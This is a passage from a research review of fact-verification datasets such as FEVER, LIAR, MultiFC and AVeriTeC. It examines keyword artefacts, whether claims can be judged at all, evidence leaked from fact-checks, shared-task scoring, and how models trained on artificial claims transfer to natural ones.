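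The outcome might have been the same with "not" included. Based on the frequencies that Schuster and colleagues published, "did not" and "does not" occur in roughly 1,900 of the 29,775 refuted training claims. A program that labeled claims with either phrase false and all others true would have a macro-F1 of about 48. FEVER would still have passed, because most of its refuted claims contain neither phrase. Its other cues are spread over many rarer expressions, such as "refused to" and "incapable of", which a test with 40 words can't detect.

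Another reason to doubt LIAR's pass is that about a sixth of its statements, those graded "barely true", probably had the wrong label in the test. PolitiFact now calls this grade "mostly false", and Thibault and colleagues say they count mostly false claims as false. But they list 52.3 percent of LIAR as true. No grade covers more than about 21 percent of the statements, so "true" and "mostly true" can't add up to that much, and the team must have counted "barely true" as true as well.

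The keyword test is good at detecting severe faults like those in IFND, but it can't show that FEVER is cleaner than natural datasets or that LIAR is as clean as FEVEROUS.

### Claims that nobody could judge

In their third test, Thibault and colleagues checked whether claims contain enough information to be judged. Eight people rated 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, about 42 from each, as feasible to judge, feasible with a web search, or not feasible. For example, the claim that Bill Clinton's death was ruled a homicide is feasible to judge because he is alive. The claim that a law lets people in Spain go running during the state of alarm requires a search to find the law. The claim that COVID-19 cases are going up because testing is going up isn't feasible to judge because it could be true of one place and month and false of another.

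The raters judged that at least half of the claims were impossible to assess without a search. Even with a search, most datasets fell short of the generous minimum set by Thibault and colleagues, that 75 percent of claims be possible to assess. FEVER, FEVEROUS, FaVIQ, Climate-FEVER and HoVer passed. HoVer's annotators turned questions and answers into claims that require several Wikipedia pages to check. LIAR, LIAR-New, X-Fact, ClaimsKG and most other natural datasets failed.

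The partly machine-written COVID-Fact failed and the natural Climate-FEVER passed, so a dataset's result doesn't depend only on whether its claims are artificial. The five datasets that passed all use evidence from Wikipedia. FEVER's ban on pronouns also helps, because its claims usually name their subject, whereas a politician in a debate can say "this bill" and rely on the audience to know which one.

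The ratings are rough. Pairs of raters agreed on 77 percent of the claims they shared, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. With 42 claims per dataset, a measured share of 75 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points, so a dataset near the threshold could have landed on either side. Disagreement is hard to settle by majority vote, because one rater can be right about a second possible meaning that the others missed. Thibault and colleagues therefore calculated each dataset's share twice, once with ties counted as feasible and once with ties counted as not feasible, and used the average. Many datasets contained a large number of infeasible claims even when ties were counted as feasible.

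The test is also somewhat unfair to LIAR, because the raters judged each claim by its text alone. LIAR's details about each speaker could clarify what some statements refer to, but they wouldn't solve the problem of statements that make more than one claim, where a single grade doesn't show a model which part was wrong. *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* found that a third of 858 randomly sampled PolitiFact articles dealt with such statements.

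Infeasible claims make the other patterns matter more. If neither the claim nor the evidence identifies the bill or month in question, a model can still do better than chance by using names, style and dates. Thibault and colleagues warn that comparisons on such data may reward the best shortcut learner. Across datasets, the share of feasible claims correlated with how accurately a language model with web search judged the claims (r = 0.56). For individual claims, however, feasibility hardly predicted whether the model would be right, partly because a model can guess correctly on a claim that nobody could judge.

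Thibault and colleagues suggest supplying the claim's date, its author or the surrounding text. This would make many natural claims possible to judge, but a speaker's name and a date can also help a model predict the verdict without evidence. A claim-only classifier for such a dataset would need the same details as the verifier, because otherwise any accuracy the verifier gained from them would be wrongly attributed to its use of evidence.

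## Does the evidence paired with real claims resemble what a fact-checker has?

A verifier can refute a claim only if it has evidence against it, and for many real false claims nobody has written any. Glockner and colleagues compare the Telemundo claim with the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines, which PolitiFact rated false. An encyclopedia contradicts the Telemundo claim because people write down which language a network broadcasts in. But until the shark rumour spread, nobody had a reason to write that vaccine production would not kill half a million sharks.

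The fact-checkers refuted the rumour by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. A text about what the vaccines contain may not mention sharks, and it counts against the claim only for a reader who knows why the claimant brought them up. Under FEVER's strict rules, a verifier given only the claim and such a text should answer NEI.

Glockner and colleagues conclude that real claims alone don't make a dataset realistic. A verifier trained with evidence that wouldn't exist for a new claim learns to depend on information it won't have when it checks one.

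### How fact-checkers refute false claims

*Global counter-evidence* is evidence that makes a claim impossible, no matter what the claimant based it on. For example, official statistics can contradict the claim that the poorest Americans gained the most in the 1980s.

Other evidence can refute a claim only with what Glockner and colleagues call a *source guarantee*, the assurance that the evidence is, or refers to, the claimant's own reason for the claim. One of their examples is a claim that people in Holland were protesting against COVID-19 measures, when the protest was actually about gas extraction. A news report on the gas protest contradicts the claim only if someone has established that both are about the same event, because there could have been two protests. Establishing this usually requires the claim's original context, such as who posted it and where.

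To find out how often fact-checkers need a source guarantee, Glockner and colleagues read the full fact-checks of 100 false claims, 50 from PolitiFact and 50 from Snopes. Half of the claims came from MultiFC and half from 2020 and 2021. They set aside 25 claims that a text-based verifier couldn't handle, such as one about a photograph of a baby dragon, and sorted the other 75 by the main strategy used to refute them.

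| Strategy | What the fact-checker shows | Example | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global counter-evidence | The claim can't be true | An interview transcript shows that Florida governor Ron DeSantis was asked about the coronavirus, contrary to the claim that he never was | 20 |
| Local counter-evidence | The claimant's reasoning or source doesn't support the claim | The tax legislation behind a claim about government "spying" on bank accounts doesn't support it | 35 |
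| Non-credible source | The claim comes from a source nobody should trust | The claim that a terrorist in Barcelona was Barack Obama's cousin came from a satirical article | 14 |
| No evidence | Nothing trustworthy supports the claim | A hypothetical case would be a secret meeting of which there is no record or witness | 5 |
| Other | Experts reject the claim | – | 1 |

Local counter-evidence and non-credible sources both require a source guarantee, so 49 of the 75 claims (65 percent) needed one. Global counter-evidence was enough for only 27 percent, with a margin of error of about ten points because the sample is small. Sorting the claims also took judgement, since a fact-check can combine several strategies. In a pilot, two of the researchers agreed on nine claims out of ten.

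The wording of a claim doesn't show which strategy it will need. The claim that 90 percent of rural women in Morocco are illiterate seems checkable against official statistics, but no comparable statistics existed. The fact-checkers refuted it because it relied on a ten-year-old document from USAID, the American aid agency. Global counter-evidence can also take a lot of work to assemble. Refuting Donald Trump's claim that nobody was thinking about illegal immigration until he announced his candidacy required counting mentions of the subject before and after the announcement.

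A verifier that searches only for text resembling the claim faces a circular problem. To use the report on the gas protest, it must first establish that the claim misdescribes that protest, which already shows that the claim is false. To avoid this problem, it must either use information from outside the claim's text or find global counter-evidence.

A verifier that has no such information would be correct to answer NEI, but that answer wouldn't help anyone combat a rumour. Datasets built from fact-checking sites also label these claims "false", so training on them penalises a verifier for giving the answer that its evidence justifies.

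### Insufficient and leaked evidence

Glockner and colleagues set two requirements for evidence. It must be *sufficient*, so that a person could justify the verdict from it, and *unleaked*, containing no information that existed only after someone had checked the claim. The requirements are hard to meet together because a fact-check is often the first text to contradict a rumour, so removing it can remove the only sufficient evidence.

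They applied both requirements to the 16 datasets they had sorted by the origin of their false claims. Six of these, including SciFact and COVID-Fact, contain no real-world misinformation. When someone alters a true claim from either of those two to make it false, the source for the original becomes global counter-evidence, so the verifier can refute the false version without identifying why anyone believed it.

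None of the other ten datasets met both requirements.

| Where the evidence comes from | Datasets | Sufficient | Unleaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers' own articles | LIAR-PLUS, PolitiHop | Yes | No |
| Wikipedia or scientific papers | Climate-FEVER, HealthVer | No | Yes |
| Documents that fact-checkers used | UKP-Snopes, PubHealth, WatClaimCheck | No | Yes |
| Web searches | MultiFC, X-Fact, an Arabic dataset | No | No |

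The documents fact-checkers used don't refute a false claim without the journalist's article, which explains how they fit together. In UKP-Snopes, annotators judged passages quoted in Snopes articles. Most of the claims are false, yet most passages with a clear stance support the claim, and annotators found no stance in 45.5 percent of cases. This happens because a fact-check links to the original rumour and to similar ones, which support the claim, and to documents that explain the claimant's mistake, which may not mention the claim.

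### The leak in MultiFC

MultiFC's makers ran their Google searches after the fact-checks had appeared. Glockner and colleagues examined 16,244 of the dataset's false or misleading claims. They flagged a search result as leaked if its address belonged to one of 19 fact-checking sites or if its text contained an expression such as "hoax" or "fact-check". About 70 percent of the claims (11,267) had at least one flagged result. Excluding fact-checking sites would have missed 2,268 of these, because other sites repeat the verdicts. For instance, a Pinterest page reported that a story about the country singer Merle Haggard leaving his estate to an LGBT group was fake news.

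The researchers then checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged claims by hand, and found leaked evidence for 97 of the flagged claims and 32 of the unflagged ones. At these rates, about 77 percent of all 16,244 claims would have leaked evidence. Only 15 of the 100 unflagged claims had refuting evidence that wasn't leaked, while 40 had supporting evidence, usually because a page repeated the misinformation.

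To test whether models exploit the leak, Glockner and colleagues trained BERT to predict verdicts from the search results without the claim. On PolitiFact claims, it reached a macro-F1 of 59.7 where at least one result was flagged and 22.1 where none was. Because these are two different groups of claims and one might be harder, they also tested the model on claims that had both kinds of result (2,103 from PolitiFact and 481 from Snopes), giving it only the leaked results and then only the unleaked ones. For comparison, they trained another BERT on the claims alone.

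| Input | PolitiFact macro-F1 | PolitiFact accuracy (%) | Snopes macro-F1 | Snopes accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked results | 58.5 | 57.6 | 25.8 | 71.9 |
| Unleaked results | 25.9 | 25.8 | 26.0 | 60.5 |
| Claim only | 29.5 | 28.8 | 29.8 | 70.4 |

Without the leaked results, BERT lost more than half its score on PolitiFact and did slightly worse than the model given only the claim. This helps explain why Hansen and colleagues' BERT did best on PolitiFact when given only the evidence.

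The Snopes figures are harder to interpret because 73 percent of those claims are "false", and a program that always chose this label would have been more accurate than BERT with any of the three inputs. Leaked results mostly made BERT label more claims "false". It correctly labelled 94 percent of the false claims with them and 74 percent without, but it also mislabelled more of the other claims.

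The experiment shows that BERT relied on leaked evidence, but not how well a model could do without it. BERT was trained on data full of leaks, which did little to make it learn anything else from the search results. A model trained only on unleaked results might do better, although the hand-checked sample suggests that those results contain little useful evidence.

Glockner and colleagues see some use for old fact-checks. Rumours recur, so matching a new post to an existing fact-check is worthwhile. But a high score on MultiFC is weak evidence of how a verifier would handle a claim that nobody has checked yet.

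### AVeriTeC's answer

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) tried to meet these objections with *AVERITEC*, a dataset of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. The evidence for each claim is a series of questions, 2.6 on average, with answers from web pages.

One annotator extracted the claim from a fact-check and added missing context, such as the country in "We have 21 million unemployed". A second annotator turned the journalist's reasoning into questions, answered them and chose a verdict. To answer the questions, this annotator could use documents linked in the fact-check, but not the fact-check itself, and had a search tool restricted to pages that Google dated before the claim. A third annotator then chose a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the last two steps, and if the verdicts still differed, the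 researchers dropped the claim.

AVeriTeC adds a fourth verdict to the usual three, for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. One claim with this verdict is the American politician Morgan Griffith's statement that the United States had reduced its greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but preliminary data showed carbon dioxide emissions rising by 3.4 percent in 2018.

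New annotators gathered evidence for 100 of the claims from scratch. Their verdicts agreed with the original ones at a kappa of 0.619, calculated with a version of the statistic suited to unbalanced labels. Fleiss' kappa, the version used for FEVER, was 0.503, compared with 0.68 for FEVER. Some drop is to be expected when annotators search the whole web instead of Wikipedia.

AVeriTeC deals best with the problem of insufficient evidence, because a person who hadn't seen the fact-check had to reach the same verdict from the evidence alone. But this requirement probably removed some of the claims that are hardest to refute, which fact-checkers still have to deal with.

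Schlichtkrull and colleagues acknowledge that the protection against leaks is only approximate. Google's estimates of when a page appeared are sometimes wrong. When annotators couldn't date a claim, they used the date of the fact-check, which left a gap of up to several days. About 6 percent of the answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had already checked the same claim. Glockner and colleagues would count these answers as leaked, but a journalist working at the time could have read them.

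AVeriTeC doesn't explicitly provide a source guarantee. It names the claimant, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that questions and answers can recover the claimant's reasons. But the annotators had read the fact-check before they wrote questions and selected evidence, so they knew what to look for, even when the evidence was older than the claim. For example, someone who asks whether COVID-19 vaccines contain squalene already knows where the shark rumour came from.

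This hindsight greatly improves retrieval. For 20 development claims, Schlichtkrull and colleagues found useful evidence for 9 when they searched with the claim and machine-written questions, and for 16 when they used the annotators' questions. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, found complete evidence for only 6 of the same claims when they searched for the claim alone.

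Evidence does seem to help a verifier on AVeriTeC. BERT's macro-F1 was 17 without evidence and 49 with the annotators' questions and answers. But this comparison overstates the benefit, because the model without evidence had learned almost nothing and scored below the 19 it would have got by always answering "refuted". Even with the annotators' evidence, BERT's accuracy was only 49 percent, while always answering "refuted" would have been right on 62 percent of the test claims. One reason for the low accuracy was a crude rule for combining answers, which labelled the evidence as conflicting whenever one answer seemed to support the claim and another to refute it.

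### The shared tasks and their scoring

Researchers have used AVeriTeC in *shared tasks*, contests in which teams build systems for the same test claims. A verdict earns credit only if the system also found adequate evidence. Checking this automatically is hard because many web pages can establish the same fact. The original score matches a system's question-answer pairs to the annotators' pairs and averages their similarity:

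u = (1/|Y|) · max_X Σ f(ŷ, y) · X(ŷ, y)

Here Y is the set of the annotators' pairs, ŷ is a pair from the system, and y is a pair from the annotators. X(ŷ, y) is 1 if the two are matched and 0 otherwise, and each pair can be matched at most once. The function f is METEOR, a measure based mainly on shared words. If u is below 0.25, the system gets no credit for that claim, even if its verdict is right.

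This threshold is demanding, because when different people gathered evidence for the same 100 claims, their sets scored an average of only 0.22 against each other, often because they had reached the same verdict using different sources or wording. To compare South Africa's alcohol consumption with that of other countries, for instance, one annotator might ask for its rank in Africa and another for the average litres per person.

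| Year | Test claims | Evidence requirement | Baseline (%) | Winner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 2,200, text | METEOR-based score of at least 0.25 | 11 | 63 |
| 2025 | 1,000, text | More than half of the reference facts | 20.2 | 33.2 |
| 2026 | 352, image and text | Model-judged score of at least 0.3 | 11.4 | 54.5 |

The winning scores can't be read as a trend because the claims, the scoring and the permitted systems all changed. The baselines changed too, and the 2025 baseline was a smaller version of the system that came second in 2024.

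For the 2024 contest, the organisers collected an average of 955 web pages per claim so that teams wouldn't have to pay for a search engine. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also reports how people rated some of the evidence the systems submitted. The automatic score had almost no correlation with these ratings (0.005 for how much of the reference evidence a system had covered). In one case, a system's evidence contradicted the reference figures but scored well because the wording was similar.

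Scoring only the verdicts avoids this problem. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists accuracies of 72.4 percent for the winner's system and 75.2 percent for the runner-up's on the development set. Always answering "refuted" would be right 61 percent of the time, so the two systems closed about 29 and 36 percent of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score.

The 2024 contest also had a leak. Because of a date-format error, the page collections for some of the 1,215 newest test claims included pages published after the claim, some of them fact-checks. Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared each team's scores on the older and newer claims, found roughly the same ranking, and concluded that the error had no major effect on any group of teams. Their figures are still consistent with a modest effect. The 12 teams that described using the supplied pages scored an average of five points higher on the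 newer claims than on the older ones, while the three that ran their own Google searches scored slightly lower, but three teams are too few to establish an effect. The organisers have since released a corrected collection.

In 2025 the organisers replaced METEOR with Ev2R, in which a language model splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and counts how many the system's evidence supports. Ev2R's scores correlated with human ratings of coverage at about 0.4, higher than METEOR's. Systems also had to use models with downloadable weights, run on one graphics processor, take at most a minute per claim and work without web access. The winning team, CTU AIC, scored 33.2 percent, down from 50 percent in 2024, when it used GPT-4o. The smaller model doesn't obviously explain the drop, because when Akhtar and colleagues put GPT-4o into the 2025 system, the score fell further, to 26.9 percent.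 However, they hadn't adapted the system to GPT-4o.

No team in 2025 scored above 10 percent on claims labelled NEI or conflicting. Some teams had stopped giving these verdicts, which barely lowers a team's score because 72 percent of the claims are refuted. A verifier for new rumours would need these verdicts, because it would often have no counter-evidence.

The 2026 contest moved to claims that combine an image with text. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, excluded fact-checking sites from the supplied pages and tried to exclude everything published after the claim. The team HUMANE won, but its score is uncertain because the automatic ratings of its evidence correlated only 0.06 with human ratings of coverage, compared with 0.31 across all teams. HUMANE submitted only text, while some of the reference evidence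 included images.

### Leaks that remain

AVeriTeC and its contests rely on search engines to exclude pages published after a claim. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) cites work from the same year showing that live search engines return pages from after the cutoff even with date filters on. The paper instead dates the evidence supplied with each benchmark claim and separates what was knowable when the claim appeared from what came later. It treats verdicts that a model memorised in training as a separate problem, because filtering the evidence cannot remove them.

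AVeriTeC orders its training and test claims by date, partly to prevent this second kind of leak. The ordering helps only if a model's training data ends before the test claims begin, and the original test claims end in December 2021. Newer claims solve the problem only briefly. HUMANE used Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data runs to January 2025, and only 22 of the 352 test claims in the 2026 contest are later than that.

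HUMANE earned credit on 16 of those 22 claims, or 73 percent, compared with 53 percent of the older ones. If its main advantage had been memorised verdicts, it should have done worse on the newer claims. But 22 claims is a small sample, and Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence on recent events is easier to find, which could hide the effect of memory.

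## Does training on artificial claims transfer to real-world claims?

Training on artificial claims partly transfers to natural ones. A verifier trained on FEVER usually does better than guessing on natural claims, and often better than a verifier trained on a different natural dataset. It does much worse than one trained on enough claims from the test dataset itself. It is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from the claims being artificial, because artificial and natural datasets also differ in size, subject, evidence and labels.

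The usual experiment is *zero-shot transfer*, in which a model trained on one dataset classifies claims from another without training on any of its examples. Pan and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind, but with only one model, RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters).

### The transfer experiment

Pan and colleagues chose eight datasets with human-annotated evidence and no more than three verdicts. They used FEVER, Climate-FEVER and SciFact in two variants each, one with single sentences as evidence ("sent") and one with longer passages ("para"), which brought the total to 11. The artificial group was FEVER, VitaminC and FoolMeTwice, and the natural group was Climate-FEVER, SciFact, PubHealth, COVID-Fact and FaVIQ. LIAR didn't qualify because it has six grades and no evidence, and the team excluded MultiFC because they considered its web pages too noisy. The natural group therefore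 has no dataset of politicians' statements.

The training sets differ greatly in size. FEVER has 145,327 training examples and VitaminC 370,653, while SciFact has 868.

Eight of the 11 variants have all three verdicts. For these, Pan and colleagues report how far the average macro-F1 falls when a model trains on another dataset instead of the test set's own training data. It falls by 36.9 percent when the model trains on artificial claims and is tested on natural ones, by 56 percent when it trains on one natural dataset and is tested on another, and by 72 percent when it trains on natural claims and is tested on artificial ones. The table shows the averages behind these figures, calculated from the published scores, and adds transfer from one artificial dataset to another. It leaves out transfer between two variants of the same dataset.

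| Training → test | Average macro-F1 | Average with own training data | Drop | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial → natural | 36.1 | 57.2 | 36.9% | 39% |
| Natural → another natural | 25.3 | 57.2 | 56% | 8% |
| Natural → artificial | 24.1 | 87.2 | 72% | 8% |
| Artificial → another artificial | 55.8 | 87.2 | 36% | 54% |

The drops are a poor measure of how well a model transfers. Models trained on natural claims score almost the same on other natural datasets (25.3) as on artificial ones (24.1). The drop on artificial datasets looks much larger only because models trained on those datasets score so high on them.

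Some of that high score comes from annotation artefacts. Park and colleagues trained BART, another pretrained language model, on FaVIQ and gave it retrieved evidence. It classified only 66.5 percent of FEVER's supported and refuted claims correctly, compared with 79 percent for a claim-only classifier. A model trained on another dataset can't use FEVER's stock phrases as cues, and a verifier shouldn't, so part of the 72 percent drop isn't a loss of fact-checking ability.

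The drops also don't account for the score a program could get without learning anything. If it always gives the same verdict, and that verdict is correct for a share p of the test claims, its F1 is 2p/(1 + p) for that verdict and 0 for the others. The macro-F1 is therefore 16.7 with three equally common verdicts and 33.3 with two. It is higher when the chosen verdict is more common than the rest, and averages about 22 for the natural test sets. The last column of the table shows how much of the gain over this constant answer remains after transfer. Training on natural claims keeps hardly any of the gain in either direction, while training on artificial claims keeps about two fifths.

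The results for each natural test set are below. "Best other natural set" excludes training on the other variant of the same dataset.

| Test set | Constant answer | FEVER-para | FEVER-sent | VitaminC | Best other natural set | Own training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER-para | 21 | 20.8 | 45.0 | 42.3 | 34.1 | 44.6 |
| Climate-FEVER-sent | 26 | 40.9 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 32.5 | 62.5 |
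| SciFact-para | 20 | 22.1 | 45.0 | 44.1 | 40.3 | 52.3 |
| SciFact-sent | 20 | 28.1 | 56.2 | 50.6 | 42.0 | 54.3 |
| PubHealth | 25 | 9.1 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 8.5 | 72.1 |

Training on FEVER-sent or VitaminC gave better results than training on the best other natural dataset in every row. But on PubHealth, every transferred model did worse than a program that always answers "supports".

### Manufactured and real falsehoods

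SciFact's false claims are negations written by an expert, whereas Climate-FEVER and PubHealth contain false claims that people really made. Grouped this way, the results suggest that training on FEVER works for artificial false claims but not for real ones. On SciFact with sentence evidence, training on FEVER-sent gives a slightly higher score than training on SciFact itself (56.2 against 54.3). Compared with training on each test set's own training data, it gives a lower score on Climate-FEVER (48.7 against 62.5) and a much lower one on PubHealth (21.6 against 72.1).

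Park and colleagues found the same split with BART. Training on FEVER gave 70.0 percent accuracy on SciFact, compared with 62.0 percent for training on SciFact's own data. On claims from Snopes, training on FEVER gave 61.6 percent, barely above the 60.1 percent for always choosing the most common verdict, while training on Snopes's own data gave 80.6 percent. These tests counted "not enough information" (NEI) as "refutes". The team also used validation claims to adjust how readily each model chose "supports", so the transfer may not have been strictly zero-shot.

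Three studies compared training on FEVER, on SciFact, and on the two in sequence. Several of the models trained on SciFact alone had learned little, so comparison with them makes transfer from FEVER look stronger than it is.

| Study | Measure | Constant answer | FEVER only | SciFact only | FEVER, then SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wadden and colleagues | Accuracy, three verdicts | 41 | 67.6 | 75.7 | 81.9 |
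| Pan and colleagues | Macro-F1, three verdicts | 20 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 76.4 |
| Park and colleagues | Accuracy, two verdicts | 58.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 76.7 |

Wadden and colleagues also used RoBERTa-large, and in their study training on SciFact beat training on FEVER by eight points. Pan and colleagues' SciFact-trained model had an F1 of only 18.5 on refuted claims, and its scores on the three verdicts imply an accuracy in the low sixties, compared with 75.7 percent for Wadden and colleagues' model. Park and colleagues' SciFact-trained model was only three points better than always giving the same answer. Training on FEVER therefore did better only in the studies where the SciFact-trained model had trained badly.

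In all three studies, training on FEVER first and SciFact second worked best. Pan and colleagues used only 150 SciFact examples for the second step, 50 per verdict, and their model still beat one trained only on SciFact, with all 868 examples, by 22 points. The SciFact-only model had far more information about scientific claims, so it probably lacked practice in comparing a claim with evidence.

An error analysis by Wadden and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They examined 44 claim-evidence pairs that their model judged correctly only if it had trained on FEVER first. Without FEVER, it answered NEI on 36 of them. Training on FEVER seemed to help it recognise relationships expressed in general phrases such as "is associated with".

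Training on FEVER did not help models find the evidence sentences in an abstract. A model trained on FEVER alone had an F1 of 48.4, compared with 72.1 for one trained on SciFact and 69.7 for one trained on both. The sentences that the FEVER model missed generally contained scientific vocabulary.

Wadden and colleagues also trained on UKP-Snopes, a natural dataset far smaller than FEVER. This gave 71.3 percent accuracy on SciFact's verdicts, 3.7 points more than training on FEVER. The difference is only about a dozen claims, and training on UKP-Snopes worked slightly less well than training on FEVER when the system also had to select the evidence.

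Other results don't fit a simple split between manufactured and real falsehoods. With longer passages as evidence, training on FEVER-sent gives a lower score on SciFact than training on SciFact's own data (45.0 against 52.3), but on Climate-FEVER it matches training on that dataset's own data (45.0 against 44.6). Averaged over the three artificial training sets and both kinds of evidence, the drop is 23 percent for SciFact and 25 percent for Climate-FEVER, but 76 percent for PubHealth.

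### Too many NEI answers

Verifiers trained on FEVER often fail on natural claims by answering "not enough info" (NEI). In *CLIMATE-FEVER*, Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2020) trained ALBERT on FEVER and tested it on 1,382 climate claims from the internet. Its accuracy was 38.8 percent, compared with 77.7 percent on FEVER. They describe the climate result as slightly better than chance, but always answering "supports" would have scored 47.4 percent.

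ALBERT labelled 80.3 percent of the supported claims NEI, 10.5 percent "supports" and 9.2 percent "refutes", so its answers other than NEI were right only slightly more often than wrong. It did better on the refuted claims, labelling 43.9 percent correctly and only 3.2 percent as supported.

Diggelmann and colleagues suspect that the low accuracy comes mainly from differences between real and artificial claims, but the two datasets also label claims differently. Each climate claim comes with five sentences that a retrieval system trained on FEVER picked from Wikipedia. The claim counts as supported if at least one sentence supports it and none refutes it. In one case, four sentences only describe the careers and earlier work of two researchers, and a verifier that reads all five together has to pick out the fifth, which reports the finding in the claim.

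Annotators were also more lenient than FEVER's rules. In one claim, the oceans would rise by six metres if the Greenland ice sheet melted, while the figure in the evidence is about seven. The annotators labelled it "supports" because the general point holds, but a verifier trained on FEVER could easily label it "refutes". Annotators often disagreed with each other, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on the same scale as kappa, averaged 0.33. Another annotator would probably have agreed with ALBERT on some of its apparent errors.

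PubHealth has a different problem with NEI, which is rare but makes up a third of the macro-F1. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, collected the dataset's 11,800 claims with journalists' explanations of the verdicts. Pan and colleagues used these explanations as evidence. Only 4 percent of the claims in their version are NEI, or about 40 of the 1,050 test claims. A model that wrongly labels many other claims NEI lowers its F1 on all three verdicts.

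The NEI label probably also means something different in PubHealth than in FEVER. PubHealth's original labels were true, false, unproven and mixture, so its NEI claims are presumably the "unproven" ones. Their evidence would then be a journalist's explanation of why nobody has established the claim. In FEVER, NEI claims come with sentences from a search that don't settle whether the claim is true. A model trained on FEVER has had no practice with a text that discusses a claim at length and concludes that it is unproven.

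Because this evidence is leaked, a model trained on PubHealth also has the advantage that it can learn the phrases journalists use to announce their conclusions. The gap between 21.6 and 72.1 therefore doesn't measure how much worse the FEVER model would do on health claims with evidence from before the fact-check.

### Results with two verdicts

Pan and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 11 variants without NEI claims, leaving only supported and refuted ones. The PubHealth score for FEVER-sent rose from 21.6 to 58.3, where a constant answer would score about 38. The SciFact-sent score rose from 56.2 to 87.4, and the Climate-FEVER-sent score from 48.7 to 80.2. Some of the rise occurs because choosing between two verdicts is easier than choosing among three.

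*Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) reports similar scores for two other systems trained on FEVER. Both match pieces of the claim with pieces of the evidence and combine the relations between them into a proof. The two systems scored 57.8 and 61.8 macro-F1 on the PubHealth claims labelled true or false. Training on FEVER therefore gives a modest ability to judge health claims, which is not apparent from Pan and colleagues' score across three verdicts.

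The two-verdict results further weaken the case for separating real from manufactured falsehoods. FEVER-sent scores 80.2 on Climate-FEVER, which has real falsehoods, but only 64.0 on COVID-Fact and 61.6 on FaVIQ, which both have manufactured ones.

On six of the seven natural test sets, the best two-verdict score came from a model trained on artificial claims. The exception was PubHealth, where a model trained on COVID-Fact scored highest, at 60.1. A program generated COVID-Fact's false claims, so this result isn't clear evidence in favor of natural data either. The table shows each training set's average score on the natural test sets, excluding any test set drawn from the same dataset. The number of examples is approximate where Pan and colleagues removed NEI claims.

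| Training set | Group | Supported and refuted examples | Average F1 on natural test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | Artificial | 315,000 | 62.5 |
| FEVER-sent | Artificial | 110,000 | 71.6 |
| FEVER-para | Artificial | 110,000 | 65.5 |
| FoolMeTwice | Artificial | 10,419 | 68.3 |
| FaVIQ | Natural | 17,008 | 54.6 |
| PubHealth | Natural | 8,000 | 57.9 |
| COVID-Fact | Natural | 3,268 | 57.1 |
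| Climate-FEVER-sent | Natural | 2,200 | 54.8 |
| SciFact-para | Natural | 560 | 38.3 |
| SciFact-sent | Natural | 560 | 37.7 |
| Climate-FEVER-para | Natural | 730 | 35.7 |

The last three models learned almost nothing that transferred. Both SciFact models score between 33 and 34 on FaVIQ and on both variants of FEVER, which is what a model would score by always giving the same verdict when two verdicts are equally common. Including these failures makes natural training data look worse than it is. The natural group averages 48.7 with them and 56.2 without them, compared with 67.0 for the artificial group.

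### Does size explain the difference?

Pan and colleagues attribute much of the success of artificial claims to dataset size. To test this, they trained each model on only 800 examples, using three verdicts. They report that natural datasets then transferred to other natural datasets slightly better than artificial ones did.

The full results in their appendix show the opposite on average. Models trained on artificial datasets score 22.2 on natural claims, while models trained on natural datasets score 19.8 on other natural datasets. The order reverses when PubHealth is excluded as a test set, with natural training data ahead by 23.7 to 22.1.

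Neither order means much, because most of the models had failed to train. With 800 examples, the FEVER-sent model scored 16.68 on FEVER's own test set, almost exactly the 16.7 that a constant answer would get. On other datasets, it and the VitaminC model scored close to what they would have by always answering "supports". The Climate-FEVER-sent model's scores match those from always answering NEI. Only the SciFact and PubHealth models scored above 50 on their own test sets.

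On PubHealth, the VitaminC model, trained on artificial claims, scored 25.0, and the Climate-FEVER-sent model, trained on natural claims, scored 2.5. A program that always answers "supports" would also score 25.0, because 60 percent of the claims are supported, and one that always answers NEI would score about 2.5. The gap between the models therefore has more to do with which answer each one defaulted to than with the kind of claim it was trained on.

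A control in another of Pan and colleagues' experiments is better evidence that training-set size matters. They trained RoBERTa-large on a random subset of FEVER-sent, the same size as a machine-generated training set. The model's average macro-F1 on the five natural test sets was 36.7, compared with 43.3 when it was trained on all of FEVER-sent. The subset and the full set had the same kinds of claims, evidence and labels, so apart from chance, the difference comes from size.

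But dataset size doesn't explain why training on artificial claims works better than training on natural ones. FoolMeTwice has only about a tenth as many supported and refuted examples as FEVER, yet its average in the two-verdict tests is just three points lower. VitaminC has nearly three times as many as FEVER and does worse. FoolMeTwice is close in size to PubHealth and smaller than FaVIQ, but on the test sets each pair shares, it beats PubHealth by 70.2 to 57.9 and FaVIQ by 69.8 to 54.6.

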